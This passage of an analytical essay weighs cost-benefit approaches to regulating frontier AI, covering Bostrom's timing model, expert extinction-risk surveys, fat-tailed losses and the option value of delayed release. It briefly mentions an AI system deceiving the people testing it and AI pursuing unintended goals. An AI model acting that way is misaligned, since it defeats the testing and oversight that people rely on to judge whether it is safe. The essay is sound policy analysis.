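The ceiling is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. Bostrom also calculates that if superintelligence added only 20 years, the ceiling would be 33%. The calculation also gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same weight as a year now. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the ceiling falls from 97% to about 44%. At 7%, the higher of the two rates that American agencies apply to money, it would be about 26%. Discounting strengthens the case for caution here because the benefit is in the distant future, whereas it usually weakens the case for preventing distant disasters. Bostrom notes that discounting can have the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better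 as well as longer, since impatient people would then want to start that life sooner.

### How long to wait

A government could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting costs lives because about 1 person in 40 dies each year of ordinary causes. In exchange, safety work shrinks the risk of the launch by a fixed percentage each year. Setting the gain from a little more waiting equal to its cost gives the risk at which to launch:

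(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, waiting helps more, so it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 3.4%.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at a 3% discount rate |
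|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | 50% | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The first row shows most clearly how the same method can give opposite advice. If the risk is 50% and waiting won't reduce it, people who don't discount the future should launch immediately, while those who discount it by 3% a year should never launch. Without discounting, very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting gains little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short because the safety work is soon done.

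Even under the patient answers, the accepted risk is high. A 19% chance that everyone dies is more than 900 times the 1-in-5,000 limit in the hypothetical release decision, and the harm is far greater than the 10 million deaths in that example.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers may learn much faster once they have the finished system to study, at least until they have solved the easier problems. In one version, superintelligence is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, and then progress slows again. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system and then pause before releasing it widely. The pause lasts about nine months if the risk today is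 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best plan at both levels of risk would be to build the system immediately and then pause.

The slogan depends on those months being productive. That is plausible for ordinary engineering faults, but less so for a system that can deceive the people testing it. Anyone who rushed to build such a system would also have given up five years in which to work on that problem first.

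*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom concludes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. According to a note at the top of the version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, working out the best timeline, all things considered, would require taking other important factors into account.

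### Whether future people count

Critics thought the omission of future people mattered far more than these notes suggested. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström found the omission especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work had helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much weight future people receive. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million years at its present size. Extinction would then eliminate a million years of future life per living person, on top of that person's own remaining years. If future people count fully and would live equally well without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 0.14%. If they count for one-hundredth as much as living people, it is about 12%. Bostrom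 could answer that future people may do much better with superintelligence, which might also protect them from other disasters, and that would raise both figures. Still, even a small weight on future people can overturn the advice to launch, whereas in Jones's model it only increases the recommended spending.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's welfare but mostly ignores their preferences. A person may want humanity to continue, or may refuse to risk everyone's life for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for such a long life, and he complains that the paper never mentions asking for people's consent. Bostrom does discuss care for relatives, which covers only concern for living people, but he concludes that it roughly cancels out because the old may want a later launch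 for their grandchildren's sake and the young an earlier one for their parents' sake.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told one critic that ethics may be so complicated that its elements need to be analysed separately, and that concern for existing people could be one of several considerations in a sounder view. Another commenter, unsatisfied, compared the paper's moral perspective to that of a person who will kill anybody to avoid dying. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now.

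The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another participant defended Bostrom with a survey in which people who were asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The evidence about public attitudes is mixed, but it gives little support to the paper's weight of exactly zero.

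A different problem arises even if only living people count. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The go/no-go calculation therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest get 1,400 years of life. Most people would surely find the second option monstrous. Adding up expected life-years leaves out the difference between sharing a danger and sacrificing most people for the benefit of a few.

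Häggström also worries about how people will use the paper. He thinks Bostrom can advance a reckless policy and then, when challenged, retreat to claiming that he was only exploring one perspective. When a commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the work that way. The objection matters for a regulator, who may see the 97% figure without the assumptions behind it, though the objection doesn't show an error in the calculation.

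### What safety work achieves

All these calculations need an estimate of how much the money or time would reduce the risk, and the estimates differ enormously. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a full year's GDP would reduce the extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point. A newer model by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that reducing risk takes far fewer resources. In it, an AI company divides its computing power among building stronger AI, safety research and serving customers during an 18-month sprint to AI that surpasses top human experts. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the stronger AI arrives no later than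 it otherwise would.

If Gan is even roughly right, a regulator who balances costs and benefits should demand much more safety research long before considering a ban. But Gan presents the numbers as results of a scenario based on people's judgements of risk. The model also assumes that safety research reliably produces knowledge that reduces the danger, and much of the sceptics' doubt is about that assumption.

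The economist Joshua Gans is one of them. He heard Jones present the spending paper at a conference and objected that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that society will not do this because AI is too valuable. On his view, the real cost of safety is the loss of AI's benefits, and Jones's model omits this cost because it assumes AI will arrive anyway.

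Gans also reports that the economist Judy Chevalier challenged the value of life used in the calculation. She inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from how much society spends on protection from asteroids. With that number in place of $10 million, even Jones's uncorrected rule of thumb gives about 0.2, so the best amount of safety spending is zero. But the asteroid budget is weak evidence, because it may show only that governments neglect rare disasters, which is the failing that Shulman and Thornley want them to correct.

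### The alternative to launching

Bostrom's comparison with surgery depends on the assumption that the patient has no other treatment. Several commenters complained that he never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, though he does calculate what would follow if it did. If the system is ready now, the risk is 50% and the discount rate is 3%, the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine has already cut death rates to the level expected from superintelligence, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also lowered to 1.5%. Bostrom thinks progress against ageing has been slow, but accepts that weaker AI might speed it up. Society could also adopt AI gradually instead of choosing between a single launch and none.

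Waiting could also turn out worse than the model assumes. AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would raise the number of deaths during a pause. Bostrom lists ways in which the pause itself could go wrong:

- Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt military projects.
- Computing power could pile up during the pause, so that progress afterwards would be sudden and harder to control.
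- A short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban.

Some of these dangers seem more likely than others, and campaigns for a pause might also do good by drawing money into safety research. Still, the dangers make the value of a perfectly run pause a poor estimate of the value of any pause a government could actually impose.

An American agency would have less freedom than Jones or Bostrom in choosing its inputs. It would take its discount rates from White House guidance and its value for a life from its own practice. But it could not find in any guidance how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives, or how much danger a year of safety research would remove.

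## Unknown probabilities and extreme losses

Cost-benefit balancing multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause. Some critics argue that nobody has a sound probability for an AI catastrophe. Others argue that the loss is so large that it dominates the calculation, however small the probability. Better forecasts would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Whether every choice implies a probability

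In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to events, from uncertainty, where they can list the events but not say how likely they are. Keynes made a similar point in 1937, writing that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability" of a European war or of a new invention becoming obsolete. Phillips-Robins recounts that the economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply this view to pandemics, nuclear war and "our subjection to robots", and think people can only tell stories about them.

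Milton Friedman replied that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, whatever they say. A New Yorker may insist that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but still take the train to work.

The Dutch book argument is meant to go further and prove that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an official will buy or sell two tickets, one priced at $10 that pays $100 if a model causes a disaster, and one priced at $80 that pays $100 if it doesn't. Anyone who buys both pays $90 and collects $100 either way, so the official loses $10. The official can avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1.

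The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of a bet. Most people offered a bet on the end of the world would refuse both sides. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker can't refuse, because doing nothing is also a policy.

This shows that regulators must choose, but their choices reveal little about what they believe. In the invented release decision, a balancing regulator who orders the delay shows only that they put the chance of disaster somewhere between 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 106. A regulator who refuses the release on worst-case grounds need not have any probability in mind. The Dutch book argument also requires only that probabilities be consistent, not that they be accurate. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 10% avoids the guaranteed loss, and so does one who puts it at one in a million, provided each assigns the remaining probability to no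 disaster.

The philosopher Jon Elster says a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubts that anyone would act on the number. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule conclude that under such uncertainty it is as rational to plan for the best case as for the worst. Phillips-Robins thinks the right response to bad estimates is to make better ones, since rules of thumb suffer from the same biases. That is sensible where better evidence exists. A law also restricts people who never accepted the estimate, and they can reasonably ask where it came from.

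### The dispute over extinction estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that no forecaster can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction caused by AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers. Scientists can even estimate the risk of an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity, by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts they have observed. AI forecasters have no comparable past events or theory, so they rely on judgement, and their estimates differ by factors of 100 or more.

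A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates for very unlikely events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate.

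Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

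Tokson objects that their principle of legitimacy would invalidate much existing law. He also argues that history offers relevant precedents: AI already exceeds human ability in some narrow fields, AI systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven less capable ones extinct. A forecaster can use such precedents to estimate the probability of each step, then multiply the estimates.

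Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it compounds the uncertainty. If each of three steps has a probability between 10% and 50%, the product lies anywhere between 0.1% and 12.5%. Tokson's claim that governments need not wait for a precise number before they act is more convincing, but it doesn't settle how costly an action an imprecise number can justify.

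### What the surveys found

Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction, or its functional equivalent, at 10% or more. The figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe in full. They asked about the danger in four ways:

| Outcome in the question | Share giving 10% or more | Median | Mean |
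|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, such as extinction | 38% | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 47% | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% | 10% | 19% |

So Tokson's majority appears on only one of the four questions, and barely. The answers also conflict. Extinction through losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But anyone who could buy the broader ticket for $5 and sell the narrower one for $10, the prices set by the two medians, would be guaranteed a profit,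 which is a Dutch book against the profession.

In a 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 15% of the researchers they contacted responded to their survey. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but nobody knows by how much.

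A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities at least let people track who predicts AI progress well. But forecasts of progress have shifted quickly. In a 2022 survey by Grace's team, researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. When the team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Experts also disagree about particular milestones. In 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts on another panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can build a record on milestones, but doubt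 that the skill would carry over to predicting extinction.

More discussion has not produced agreement. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptical and worried forecasters in a later project narrowed a gap of 20 percentage points by about one point. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites individual estimates that range even more widely, from 99% by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher.

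The newest forecasts are more useful to a regulator because they depend on stated conditions. In May and June 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the institute's memo on biological risk, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

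Even recent expert panels can give very different estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. According to a summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years. Catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031, implying a chance of roughly 16% by then. The 18 risks overlap, and including intangible harm widens the definition, but those differences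 probably don't explain the whole gap.

A regulator can't learn from these surveys whether the risk of extinction is 0.4% or 5%. But treating the risk as zero would also be an estimate, and few of the people surveyed would support it.

### Losses that outgrow their probabilities

Even if somebody knew the probabilities, balancing could still fail if the worst outcomes were bad enough. People's heights cluster around an average, and nobody is twelve feet tall, but stock prices sometimes move much further than a bell curve would predict. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the main American share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, when a bell curve fitted to the same data would predict about 16%. Statisticians say that such distributions have fat tails, as do those of pandemics, wars and earthquakes.

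The economist Martin Weitzman showed how fat tails can affect an expected value. The table below uses invented numbers, with lost welfare expressed in money. Each loss is ten times as large as the one above it. It is also a hundred times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

| Loss | Thin tail: chance | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: chance | Fat tail: expected loss |
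|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 500 | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 1 million | $0.1 billion | 1 in 2,500 | $40 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 in 100 million | $0.01 billion | 1 in 12,500 | $80 billion |
| $10,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | $0.001 billion | 1 in 62,500 | $160 billion |

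The thin-tailed total settles at about $11 billion, and leaving out the last three rows would barely change it. The fat-tailed total grows without limit because each row adds twice as much as the one before. Most of that total therefore comes from the least likely outcomes, which are the ones people know least about.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that under two assumptions the expected loss from climate change is infinite, which would imply that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid it. The first assumption is that the probability distribution for warming has a fat tail. If carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, the planet will probably warm by two to five degrees, but scientists don't know the shape of the distribution beyond that. On a bell curve, warming of more than about six degrees is very unlikely, while with a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees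 is above 1%. The second assumption is that the welfare loss has no upper limit as consumption falls toward zero. In the formulas economists commonly use, falling to a hundredth of today's consumption is roughly ten times as bad as falling to a tenth, and falling to a thousandth is ten times worse again.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The tail of the probability distribution must be fat enough, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still be used.

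The harm from AI has a natural limit if the worst case is that everyone dies. But the analyst then has to put a dollar value on extinction, and the answer depends largely on that value. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives $80,000 trillion. In the fat-tailed case, the expected loss is $130 billion if losses are capped at Posner's figure and $630 billion if they are capped at the higher one. A programme that removed the whole danger for $300 billion would therefore fail the cost-benefit test under the lower cap and pass it easily under the higher one.

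A related worry is that any sufficiently frightening story could force a regulator to act. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If a regulator had put a high enough monetary value on avoiding extinction, that suggestion alone could have justified a ban. Phillips-Robins answers that the more extravagant a claim is, the less weight its numbers deserve, and that agencies should always be able to make a plausible case in words as well. This answers the accelerator story but does less to rule out AI risk, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far from tiny.

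### Break-even analysis and ranges

Break-even analysis avoids asking for the exact probability of disaster. For the delay in the invented release decision, the threshold of about 1 in 1,700 is the chance p at which half the expected loss equals the cost of waiting:

½ × p × $100 trillion = $30 billion

The threshold moves a long way if the disaster is larger or the safeguard weaker:

| Size of disaster | Delay cuts the risk by half | By a tenth | By a hundredth |
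|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 1 in 170 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 million deaths | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

If the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction were spread equally across 200 model releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 53,000. The delay would then be worth its cost if it cut that risk by half or by a tenth, but not if it cut it by a hundredth. The regulator therefore mostly needs to know how well the safeguard works. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, another reader similarly argued that policy depends on what an intervention would change, which an overall probability of doom doesn't measure.

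The same numbers also show how a small chance of an extreme loss can swamp the benefits, a problem that break-even analysis reveals but cannot solve. A 1 in 53,000 chance of losing $80,000 trillion is an expected loss of about $1.5 trillion, three times the model's $500 billion of benefit. Even after a delay that halved the risk, the expected loss would exceed the benefit. A balancing regulator that priced extinction like any other set of deaths would therefore refuse to release this very valuable model at all, even using the more sceptical group's forecast.

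It can still settle some disagreements when the possible loss is smaller. In the original example, the optimistic expert team puts the chance of 10 million deaths at 1 in 10,000, and the pessimistic team puts it at 1 in 50. Delay leaves society $25 billion worse off than immediate release if the optimists are right, and $970 billion better off if the pessimists are right. Delay is the best of the three options as long as the regulator gives the pessimists between about a 2.5% and a 47% chance of being right. Officials who could never agree on the danger might well agree that the chance falls in that range, which is still a judgment about probability but a much less demanding one.

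### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

All of these methods start from a disaster somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the harder problem with frontier AI is that analysts haven't imagined many of the possible disasters, so they can't assign them a probability. An analyst who relies on past events leaves these disasters out, which amounts to treating their risk as zero.

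Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers a detailed scenario of an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks what they would lose. Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write similar scenarios about AI. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. Separate underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would publish the scenario and the revised estimates, then start on another.

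Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers apart from the underwriters because a vivid story can make its author overestimate the danger. Sceptical underwriters can give a terrifying story a probability close to zero. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can lead a regulator to ban something harmless.

The insurance precedent supports only half of the proposal. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate their losses if the bomb goes off, but not the chance that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimating that chance hopeless. With no real event to check against, repeated rounds might make the underwriters more confident without making them more accurate. The mathematical model also assumes that underwriters' errors in pricing losses average out to zero, which excludes shared bias, and that the expected loss is finite,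 which excludes Weitzman's problem.

The stories may be worth writing even if nobody believes the probabilities. A detailed account of a disaster shows where someone could have interrupted it. In the subway case, an AI company could watch for requests to design cheap poisons, and a suspicious request could prompt the security services to check which laboratories hold the ingredients.

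## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In most of the calculations so far, a regulator decides once, using the evidence available that day. A regulator who waits may know more next year, and that extra knowledge is worth most when the release is irreversible.

Irreversible harm is different from large harm. A software fault that stops a country's card payments for a week could cost billions, but the payments resume. The extinction of an obscure beetle does people almost no harm, but it is permanent. The size of a harm affects how much a regulator should spend to avoid it. Irreversibility matters separately because it removes the chance to correct a mistake.

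### The Arrow-Fisher-Henry result

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of wild land, which an owner can leave alone now and build on later, but can't easily restore once it's built on.

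The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI model. Releasing it brings $10 billion in the first year. In the second year, it brings another $20 billion if the model turns out to be safe, which has a probability of 0.6, or causes a loss of $30 billion if it turns out to be harmful. The expected value of the second year is zero, so release is worth $10 billion and passes a simple cost-benefit test.

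| Choice | First year | Second year if safe (0.6) | Second year if harmful (0.4) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | $10 billion | $20 billion | −$30 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait a year and learn which is true | none | $20 billion | none | $12 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | none | $20 billion | −$30 billion | $0 |
| Release now and withdraw if harmful | $10 billion | $20 billion | none | $22 billion |

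Waiting gives up the first $10 billion, but a regulator who learns the truth can then release the model only if it is safe. Waiting is worth $12 billion, so it is the better choice. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Here the option value is $12 billion, the difference between waiting with and without learning.

Waiting can easily lose its advantage. A year's wait is better than immediate release only if its chance of revealing the truth is above 5 in 6. Immediate release is also better if the discount rate is above 20%. If the company can withdraw the model before it does harm, waiting loses $10 billion.

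Cost-benefit balancing can account for option value, so option value is not an objection to the method itself. An analyst who includes "wait and learn" among the alternatives gets the right answer by adding up expected values as usual. The mistake is to compare releasing now only with never releasing.

### Learning with time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

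immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage enters separately, through the loss. If η were zero, the right-hand side would be zero however large the damage, because every sector would stop using the technology.

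Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it arrives, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and an η of one half. The chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption is slower for the faster-improving technology because its potential for damage grows along with its abilities, while a short delay gives up little of its long-run benefit.

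These dates are hard to take literally. The formula assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so it implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years in the slower case or 9 in the faster one. The more important assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology.

Gans, who also criticised Jones's spending model, reverses that assumption. In the model that Gans (2024) set out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If nobody uses it, nobody learns anything. Suppose that adoption is reversible, that each period of use brings a benefit b, and that harmful AI also does damage d. Full adoption is then worthwhile when:

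b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears, where δ is the weight on the second period. If the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. Without learning, the limit would be 25%. Between those limits, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to continue.

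The table shows Gans's results on how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

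So even when nobody can reverse adoption, learning can be a reason to adopt some AI early. How much to adopt depends on how small a trial can be and still show whether the AI is harmful. Suppose that, in the invented case, the chance of discovering that the model is harmful equals the share of customers who receive it, and nobody can take it back from them. The best first step is then to release it to about 92% of customers, which is worth $10.1 billion, barely more than releasing it to everyone. But if a trial with 1% of customers would show whether the model is harmful, that trial is worth almost $12 billion.

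### Trials, liability and speed limits

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, mostly assume that small trials work. A developer chooses how novel to make an AI system, and the more novel it is, the less anyone knows about its side effects. Since the developer bears only a small part of the harm to other people, it releases some systems with moderately uncertain side effects immediately, even though society would be better off if it ran a trial first.

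Making the developer pay for any harm would solve this problem if the developer could pay in full. In the invented case, a company that collected all the benefits and paid for all the losses would wait, because waiting is worth $12 billion and immediate release is worth $10 billion. But if bankruptcy limited its payment to $10 billion, immediate release would be worth $18 billion to the company, and it would go ahead. The government could instead charge for the expected harm in advance. But when the company and the regulator disagree about the danger, the right charge depends on the company's private beliefs, and the company would gain by misreporting them.

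Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to decide which systems need a trial and to approve or refuse them afterwards, much as it does with drugs. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), an earlier draft of their paper found that combining trials with limited liability would give the best result. In the revised paper, they treat the limit on liability as a reason developers take too much risk. They also concede that trials and approval don't fully solve the problem, because developers may still build more novel systems than is best for society.

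Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They study a policy in which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. A company that stays below the cap has its own reasons for caution, and because society has more to lose, it benefits from that caution too.

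This speed limit is a hard constraint derived from an expected-value calculation. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. But to set the limit, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be.

### What a delay can teach

Whether waiting yields information depends on the harm. Gans points out that a laboratory can't reproduce how students, workers or social media users will change their behaviour over several years. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds misinformation and the replacement of workers as examples. For such harms, regulators may learn very little from a long delay before release.

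The case for learning from use is much weaker for catastrophic misuse. Testers can measure how much a model helps with making a pathogen without giving the public access, and learning this from a real attack would be disastrous. Wider access can still reveal weaknesses that the developer missed, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. But this supports giving more testers access before release, and releasing in stages, more than it supports releasing to everybody at once.

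A delay also helps only if someone uses the time for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's study of computing power, compares rules for an AI company under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause combined with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. Rules that delayed development late in the process did not consistently lower it. These results come from a scenario, but they matter for the mandatory waiting periods that some people proposed in 2026, which could easily produce delay without research.

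### Which steps nobody can take back

A company can end access to a model on its own servers within hours, but not access to weights it has published. OpenAI could therefore close ChatGPT tomorrow, though nobody could withdraw the transformer, the design behind it. Kellogg Insight describes withdrawing ChatGPT as all but impossible because so many open-source applications already use the transformer, but this confuses the product with the design.

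Option value is therefore a reason to offer a model through servers first and decide later whether to publish its weights. In the invented case, offering the model through servers for a year and then deciding is worth $22 billion, compared with $10 billion for publishing the weights immediately. Immediate publication would have to bring more than $12 billion in extra benefits to be the better choice.

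But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. The $22 billion figure holds only if a warning always arrives before the loss. Release through servers still beats waiting if the warning arrives in time in more than 1 in 6 of the harmful cases. If the possible loss is $3 trillion instead of $30 billion, the warning must arrive in time in more than 99 out of 100. Being able to withdraw a model therefore protects well against harms that build up slowly, but poorly against a pandemic that begins with one conversation.

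Some uses fall between these extremes because people could abandon them but probably wouldn't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In a commentary, Gans (2024) urged governments to make AI adoption more reversible, perhaps by changing institutions and infrastructure. If that is feasible, it seems better than waiting, because society could get the early benefits and still be able to reverse course later.

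### What waiting loses for good

Delay also causes irreversible harm. People die before a treatment that could have saved them arrives, and these deaths drive Bostrom's calculation of the optimal delay. They don't refute the case for option value, because the first year's $10 billion already represents whatever is lost by waiting. But a regulator who doesn't count them will wait too often.

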